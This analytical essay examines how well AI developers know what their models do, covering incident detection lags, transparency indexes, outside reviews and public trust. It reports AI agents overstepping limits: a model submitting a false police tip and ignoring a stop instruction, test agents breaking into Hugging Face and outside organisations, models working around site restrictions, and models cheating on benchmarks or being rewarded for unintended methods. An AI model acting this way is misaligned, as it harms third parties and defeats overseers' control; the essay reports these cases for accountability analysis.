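To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

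That is fairly reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts. The 30 random ones don't help check this, because they came from known red-teaming. A random sample of the conversations Sonnet 5 didn't flag would have been a better test of what it missed.

Anthropic seems to have found the missing filters itself, but it learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks before Anthropic found out, and for about two of those weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it contained it within 90 minutes.

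In its August risk report, Anthropic sensibly concluded from the missing filters that similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely. The same report describes at least one such problem, a filter on training data that had done nothing for several generations of models. Mowshowitz worries less about any single mistake than about how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect.

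### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

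Anthropic had tried to anticipate what could go wrong. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's list of forbidden actions, which included logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms. A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In another test, the company told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

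On 28 September, Anthropic found a false tip that its Claude model had submitted, and it told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police, who hadn't known about the tip, then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police accepted that the damage was small but called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

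Anthropic's October report on the tip also described more capable models working around obstacles on real websites. Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation after the university's analysis tool returned an error, and Mythos 5 reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic calls this "persistence". It said the incidents had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

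The company responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began removing training exercises that reward models for getting around restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that, in Anthropic's tests, its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases. This is weak evidence that the tools will block new cases, because the company already knew what the reported ones looked like. Cutting off internet access, if it works, doesn't depend on guessing what a model will try.

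### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had believed its tests were well contained. Even in its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the tests ran "in a highly isolated environment".

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first and announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned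 that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that it was investigating the same incident.

OpenAI said in its statement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's systems, but a reader could easily miss that the victim had caught the attack several days earlier.

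Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that such signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As with GPT-4o, a few employees had noticed something that the company as a whole failed to act on. A rule that unexplained internet access stops a test might have fixed this, but more research into the model wouldn't have.

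OpenAI also learned from its investigation that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for completing tasks by unintended methods, which may have reinforced the behaviour. In its July statement, OpenAI had said that it ran the test without the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full hacking ability. That is reasonable, but it makes the isolation much more important. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation, monitored the agents' reasoning and actions more closely, and accepted controls that slow its research.

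Two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. It found break-ins at outside organisations the same day and stopped all such tests. According to Anthropic, the earliest break-in happened in April, so the company had missed it for about three months. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and had believed this itself.

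### Comparing the lags

| Incident | Start | Developer's discovery | Detection lag | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" posts | 14 May 2025 | Probably the same day | Hours | Probably X users |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | At most 16 hours | Probably X users |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | A few testers before launch, then users |
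| Hugging Face attack | Peak on 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 7 to 9 days | Hugging Face |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic |
| Missing biological filters | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | Apparently Anthropic |

The shortest lags belong to failures that millions of people could see. Users of ChatGPT and Grok in effect monitored those products for the developers, but nobody outside Anthropic could have seen that a filter was off. A long lag therefore partly reflects how hard a failure was to see. Ranking the companies by these figures would be unfair to Anthropic and would favor any company that never checks its records for old mistakes, since the mistakes it missed would have no recorded lag.

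The length of OpenAI's lag also depends on when the count starts. It would be nearly eight weeks if counted from the first warning signs in late May to the company's realisation on 20 July.

The table also can't show that developers are getting faster at discovering incidents. In December 2026, it can't include an incident from September that the developer will take six months to discover. Recent incidents with long lags are always missing, so the known recent ones will tend to have short lags even if developers haven't improved.

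A company can also know about a problem for some time before it tells anyone. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after recognising it. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the tip, and about four months to publicly disclose the gap in its filters. Legal duties to report incidents can shorten these delays, but only for problems the company has noticed.

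### The incidents that are missing

The public sees only incidents that a developer, or somebody else, has discovered and disclosed:

published incidents = actual incidents × share discovered × share disclosed

A careful company that has 20 incidents, discovers 80% of them and publishes all of those would report 16. A careless company that has 100 incidents, discovers 20% of them and publishes half of those would report 10, so it would look safer despite having five times as many incidents.

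Events in 2026 suggest that developers do not always know what their models have done. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins for months but didn't discover the break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's dates show that it found its incidents because it searched harder, not because they had suddenly become more common, though a sudden rise could still explain other disclosures.

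Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a far wider search brought the total to four. Finding only one more among some 3,400 times as many transcripts suggests that incidents of this kind are rare. But a search can miss failures it wasn't designed to find, and the false police tip was a different kind of failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that when the company looked for faults in how it had isolated its tests, it found various errors that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in outside the tests.

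Developers could estimate how many incidents they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Two teams would search the same records separately. If one found 10 incidents, the other found 8, and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. The teams would have found 14 different incidents between them, so about 6 would still be missing. This works only if the teams search in different ways. If both tend to miss the same incidents, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

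Published incidents can prove that a developer was wrong about something, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it is wrong, and they can make developers seem more ignorant than they are. By early May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and people mostly remember the one it withdrew. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, and nobody writes a report about the other runs, in which the company's beliefs about the model may have been accurate.

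Disclosing incidents can expose companies to legal action, which probably lowers the share they publish. OpenAI has faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general over the Hugging Face attack and a lawsuit from an AI safety group, which it calls "completely without merit". Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's openness and thinks its rate of mistakes is no worse than he expected, provided that the published mistakes are a large and representative share of the total. But Anthropic withheld one incident entirely from its August report.

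Anthropic says it publishes failures such as the missing filters partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. When The Next Web reported on those filters in August, it noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals' filters may have worked throughout, or the companies may not have checked them.

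## What outsiders can check, and what companies do not disclose

To find out which, someone from outside would need the filters' logs, or a frank conversation with the staff who run them.

Reviewers can tell whether a company doesn't know something or hasn't disclosed it by comparing what it publishes with what it keeps private. METR (2025) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage, the danger that a model secretly works against the people using it. METR read the drafts with and without redactions, asked questions, and received more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. If an answer appears in the full draft but not the public one, the company knew it and left it out, but if the staff can't give an answer either, they probably don't know.

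Access to raw data and staff can reveal more than a document, which contains only what the writers thought to include. In METR's study of Anthropic's pace, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, and its own researchers were unsure what that evidence meant.

Outsiders can also test released models without the developer's help. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, began publishing results on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used only 25 scenarios, but differences that large are unlikely to be noise. The results don't show whether xAI and Google already knew how often their models cheated.

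### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. Of these questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its design, test results and safeguards, and 36 are about what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company handles misuse. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure, even if the information is unflattering, such as a large carbon footprint.

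The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled six more from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

One scoring rule is especially useful for telling whether a developer does not know something or has not disclosed it. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, but it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know.

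Most of the low scores seem to reflect companies withholding information they have. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the answers to 30 questions, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33. Each figure is about half the number of points that company missed. Many of the questions are also about things a developer almost certainly knows, such as how much data it used and what the model cost to build. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the cost. IBM put it at about $10 million for a small model.

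| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | – | 14 | – |

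The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which the researchers usually shorten to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' summary of the results, presents this as a fall in transparency but notes that the criteria changed. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter.

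The mix of companies also changed, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points, while the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. But that six-point average includes large gains by IBM and Writer. The other seven companies lost an average of about 15 points.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the rest averaged 25, partly because companies can disclose information that no researcher could have found. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may partly explain its five-point fall.

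The clearest evidence that companies disclose less comes from facts they used to publish and then stopped publishing. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4, which it released without a technical report. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, although its use of Microsoft's data centres was widely known. The decline is therefore real, but smaller and less uniform than a fall from 58 to 40 implies.

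Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for disclosing how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Twelve of the 13 companies published test scores, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how many test questions had also been in the training data.

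That overlap can make a model seem more capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, but 30 of the 100 problems in a test were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 30 + 0.6 × 70, or 72%. The index can't show whether companies measured the overlap and didn't disclose it or never measured it.

Developers sometimes don't disclose how their systems are used because the customer has that information and they don't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that journalists pressed Dario Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use stayed within Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

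### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on how responsibly they behave as well as how much they disclose. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, including dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection and military use. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Not every expert graded every area.

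Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them.

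The institute acknowledges the index's main weakness, which is that its staff rely mostly on public information, can't verify what companies tell them, and have to assume that official reports are true. The reviewers counted Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" among the industry's constructive efforts. These filters had been missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms for 11 months, but Anthropic didn't disclose the gap until August, and the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

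A company can get a low grade because it does little about safety or because it discloses little of its safety work. The experts chose their own weights for the 37 items, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (2.66 to 2.28, where an A is 4) is larger than the ordinary disagreement between experts.

The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, so it isn't neutral. One of the 37 items is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These items reward companies for agreeing and cooperating with the institute, though two items can't explain the gap between a C+ and an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety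 Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Gray Swan's tests come closer to showing how safely a particular model performs.

### Claims that outsiders corrected or confirmed

Specific claims about what a model can do are easier to check than a company's overall conduct. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 and placed second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned only in the small print. The version Meta had released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

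Meta knew which version it had entered but did not disclose it clearly. Singh and colleagues also found, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good models are scored with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. A company can therefore mislead people by publishing only its best result, even if it reports that result accurately.

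An outside check of OpenAI's claim about its o3 model gave a more mixed result. In December 2024 the company said that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which created the test, measured a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the December one.

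OpenAI had announced another o3 result that December, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and outsiders confirmed that one. The foundation behind the puzzles ran the test itself on problems it had kept private, and measured 75.7%, or 87.5% when o3 used far more computing power. OpenAI never released that version of o3 to customers. The released version later scored 53% at its medium setting.

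Google DeepMind got clearer confirmation in July 2025, when official graders from the International Mathematical Olympiad marked its model's solutions and awarded 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score that month, but it had recruited former medallists to do the marking. The official graders checked only the answers, so they could not confirm the conditions under which DeepMind's model had produced them.

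In these cases the developers mostly knew what their models could do. The disputes were about which version they had tested, how much computing power they had used, and which results they had chosen to publish. Outsiders could resolve these disputes by testing the released models.

### The terms of outside reviews

Outsiders need a company's permission to examine unreleased models or internal data, and the company can set conditions. METR, which has probably done more of these reviews than anyone else, has published many of the conditions it accepted.

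| METR's review | What METR could examine | What companies could withhold or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | The staff survey's questions and other unpublished material | Anthropic could veto publication |
| Agents used inside four companies, February–March 2026 | The most capable internal models, with their full written reasoning | A company could redact its own information or leave without any announcement, but couldn't veto the report |
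| Anthropic's pace of progress, August–October 2026 | Internal measurements and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything, hold back some data and keep sensitive topics out of interviews |

The four-company review gave METR more editorial independence than earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. But companies could leave the review without the public being told, which could bias the results. If five companies joined and the one with the worst problems left, the public would see a fairly reassuring report on the other four. Readers of the actual report can't tell whether that happened.

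Readers can't see every redaction. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is reasonable editing, but it leaves open whether METR treated weak flattering claims the same way. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though many readers would want them.

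METR depends on the companies in other ways. Donations fund it, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that it also uses free model access from companies for its own research and engineering. Companies can carry on without an evaluator, but an evaluator can't do much of its job without access to their models.

METR has still been willing to criticize Anthropic, as it did in its review of the February risk report. Two months before that review, METR (2026) had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Publishing both criticism and approval makes METR more believable than a reviewer that only approves. But each review has a limited scope. METR's review of the February report, for example, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of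 its evidence unpublished.

More outside checks are planned. Anthropic has committed to hosting evaluators inside the company, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI will allow some form of this too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors whom a company hires and pays may have even more reason than METR to keep that company happy, so the terms they work under will matter as much as their expertise. METR (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

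### The case for secrecy

Companies give several reasons for withholding information, and some are good. Google told the transparency researchers that describing its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. Google also argued that someone could work out its methods by combining figures on computing power and model size with other details. ETV Bharat reproduces Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions in METR's November study. His argument was partly about safety, because he said that helping rivals go faster would worsen the danger METR was warning about.

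McCandlish's argument is strongest for methods. If Anthropic has found a much better way to train models, publishing it would help every competitor, including the less careful ones. IBM's score of 95 doesn't refute this, because the IBM model in the index is far from the frontier, so IBM has fewer secrets that a leading developer would want.

The argument is much weaker for results. No rival could have trained a better model by learning that Anthropic privately thought its speed-up might exceed a factor of two. Nor would it help a rival train one to know how many incidents a company has found, how it worded a staff survey, or what share of test questions were in its training data. OpenAI has since published years of its own pre-training measurements but not its training methods, so a frontier developer can evidently disclose how fast it is progressing without explaining how.

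Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but companies don't apply it consistently. Anthropic and Google both cite it to justify withholding other information, yet they disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the transparency index's point for that topic. Google says it doesn't report environmental effects because the industry has no standard method. That reason is even weaker, because Google could publish an estimate and explain how it was calculated.

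Companies also have reasons for staying silent that they are less likely to mention. These are understandable, but they protect the company rather than the public. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing risk results could expose developers to claims from people their models have harmed.

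Even where secrecy from rivals is justified, a company can show the material to a reviewer who promises not to publish it. To its credit, Anthropic did this with METR. But Anthropic also decided what to redact. METR had read the redacted material and could have judged which parts would actually have helped competitors, but under the terms Mowshowitz describes, it had no say in the redactions.

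## How the gaps affect public trust

Few people will read METR's reviews, redacted or not. Most judge AI companies from news stories, their own use of chatbots and what they already think of large firms.

### Do people think developers control their systems?

Pollsters rarely ask directly how gaps in developers' understanding affect public trust. The clearest result comes from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit. It found that 27% of American adults trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. The survey predates Amodei's essay on interpretability and the break-ins of 2026, so it can't show how people reacted to either.

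Newer polls tend to ask what developers should do. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. But a person could agree with that and still think OpenAI has its current models under control. People also tend to agree with poll statements, and this one came without a counterargument. When the same voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, only 21% chose the ban.

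Many people also know little about what the companies are trying to do. Public First found that 44% of Americans hadn't known that leading developers were aiming for superintelligence. Since that is the industry's main goal, the debate about interpretability is probably even less well known.

### Trust in companies, chatbots and government

There is much more evidence on whether people trust the companies in general. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) both repeat questions from earlier years. Anthropic (2026) paid for a far larger survey, for which the polling company YouGov did the fieldwork. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a telephone poll by Quinnipiac University.

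| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use" AI responsibly | 59% had "not too much" or none | 59% in August 2024 |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% had "a lot" or "some" | 31% in 2025 |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, late 2025 | Trust in AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trusted them | None |
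| The Decoder, on Quinnipiac | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | Whether organisations that represent their interests are leading AI development | 5% thought so, 47% did not | None given |

Trust is low in all four, but it hasn't collapsed. Pew's figure didn't change in 18 months, and Gallup's is still a little above its level in 2023 and 2024. Both questions also cover ordinary businesses that use AI, such as banks and shops, so they only roughly measure trust in frontier developers. Anthropic's question measures it more directly. The company has an interest in the answer, but it published a result that put AI companies below every other institution in the survey, including the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%).

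Trust has recently fallen most among young adults. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI dropped from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

People trust the products more than the companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 55% trusted AI chatbots but about 34% trusted AI companies. Trust in AI also depends on the task. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens and found that 47% trusted AI at least "a fair amount" to provide accurate information, while 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

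Quinnipiac University (2026) found a much lower figure for information, largely because of the wording. It asked how much of the time people could trust what AI generates, and 21% answered "most" or "almost all" of the time. Someone who trusts a chatbot a fair amount might well answer "only some of the time". More people are also using AI for research (51%, up from 37% a year earlier). It's sensible to use an unreliable source if you can check the answer, so people can distrust AI and still use it more, though one of Quinnipiac's professors called this a striking contradiction.

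Americans doubt the government as well. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The figure for companies was 59%. In Anthropic's survey, the government did slightly better than AI companies. Both results could be right, because Pew asked whether the government could do the job, while Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions. Still, YouGov found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

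Much of this distrust is specific to richer countries. A study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found people in emerging economies more willing to trust AI, according to Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports average net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) of around +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia, and finds the distrust almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world.

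### What happens when a source admits uncertainty

A company that admits ignorance may lose less trust than it might reasonably fear. In experiments in other fields, the loss was small, at least when the admission was specific. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read a figure on a topic such as unemployment or immigration. Some also saw a numerical range, while others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

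One likely reason is that readers can see from a range how wrong the number might be, but have to guess when they get only a vague warning. METR gave readers a range for Anthropic's speed-up. Amodei's admission that developers don't understand their own models is vaguer than anything van der Bles and colleagues tested, because it contains no estimate. It may reduce trust more than a range would, but their experiments can't show how much.

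False certainty can also reduce trust. Batteux and colleagues tested this with 328 British adults in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). Half read a confident government announcement about Covid vaccines, and half read one that acknowledged uncertainty. Both groups then read conflicting information about how well the vaccines worked. Trust in the government fell further in the group that had read the confident version, by 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56). If the changes in trust follow a bell curve, the average person in that group lost more trust than about 63% of the other group.

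In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive and balanced messages about vaccines and nuclear power. Readers overall found the balanced messages at least as trustworthy, and those who started out neutral or negative found them more trustworthy. This is encouraging for AI companies, since much of their audience is neutral or negative.

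But the participants in these experiments weren't listening to a company with a product to sell. People who suspect that talk of mysterious AI is marketing may see an admission of uncertainty as marketing too. The stakes also differ. Amodei has given a range for the chance that AI destroys humanity, but putting numbers on that risk seems unlikely to reassure anyone. The vaccine result seems the most likely to apply to AI companies, because it depends on evidence contradicting a confident claim, as has already happened with OpenAI's claims about the isolation of its hacking tests.

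### Three explanations of low trust

People might distrust AI companies because the companies admit that they don't understand their products. They might also object to companies that warn of disaster while rushing to build AI. Either or both could be true, and people might also be worried about things that have little to do with understanding, such as jobs and electricity bills.

The evidence that the gaps reduce trust is weakest for admitted ignorance. Pew's figure was the same before and after Amodei's 2025 essay, although most people probably never heard of the essay. The companies that have admitted the most also don't stand out as the least trusted. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a poll of 1,566 registered voters, gives net ratings of −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg, who has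 said far less about the limits of Meta's understanding. But voters also know Zuckerberg from two decades of Facebook, so this comparison is weak evidence against an effect. The international pattern is better evidence, because companies make the same admissions worldwide and trust is still high in much of the world, though the admissions may get less press coverage there.

Groups such as Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, accuse AI companies of hypocrisy. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* criticizes the companies for warning of catastrophe for years and then lobbying on a massive scale. Americans do doubt the companies' motives. In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine. But people could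 believe this without ever having heard an AI company's warnings, so the poll doesn't show that the contrast between the companies' words and conduct is what bothers them.

Some of the distrust is directed at large companies in general rather than at AI. In June, Gallup (2026) found that only 20% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in large technology companies, and 17% in big business. Pew's equivalent figure for companies' responsible use of AI was 8%. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but AI companies would probably have a trust problem even if they understood their models perfectly.

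Jobs are the most common worry in Anthropic's survey, at 64%. Worry about jobs is also consistent with the fall in trust among young people, because in Gallup's survey the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the same year. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* ranks the trustworthiness and reliability of models just ahead of jobs among voters' worries. That ranking gives some support to the idea that developers' ignorance affects trust, though people can find a chatbot unreliable without knowing whether its developer understands it.

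Opposition to data centres seems to be partly separate from concern about AI itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys conducted about four months apart; 1,241 people took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Neither survey measured trust in AI companies, so the results can't show whether it fell too.

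A randomised experiment could separate the three explanations better than any of these polls. Researchers could show one group a real admission of ignorance, a second a company's warnings next to its lobbying record, a third a story about data centres and electricity bills, and a fourth something unrelated, then ask everyone the same question about trust. Each group would need about 1,150 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 22%. The total, about 4,600, is fewer than Pew surveyed in February.

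Experiments of this kind measure the effect of reading one passage, and that effect may fade within days. Researchers could therefore add questions about trust, jobs and developers' understanding to a panel like Annenberg's and ask them before and after major events. They could also compare places with and without new data centres. People across the country can read the same admissions, so a larger fall in trust near the data centres would point to local grievances.

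### How much trust do the companies deserve?

More trust isn't necessarily better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy rather than more trust in general. Suppose 90% of one company's safety claims hold up and 60% of another's do, and the public believes 75% of each company's claims. If a campaign raises belief in both to 85%, the gap between belief and accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 for the first company but grows from 15 to 25 for the second, so the total error is still 30 points.

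Misplaced trust could also weaken demand for safeguards. In American survey data from 2023, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of restrictions on AI (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). This is a correlation, but it suggests why a company might want the public's trust whether or not it has earned it.

The public's view of individual AI companies doesn't closely match expert assessments of their safety. In the Veleonis poll, voters on balance viewed Google favourably and Anthropic unfavourably, but the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute put Anthropic slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Veleonis attributes the difference to what the brands are known for, such as search and office software. When it asked which of eight companies people trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose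 none or weren't sure, and Google came first with 10%. It is reasonable to be unsure, given how little most voters can find out about any of these companies.

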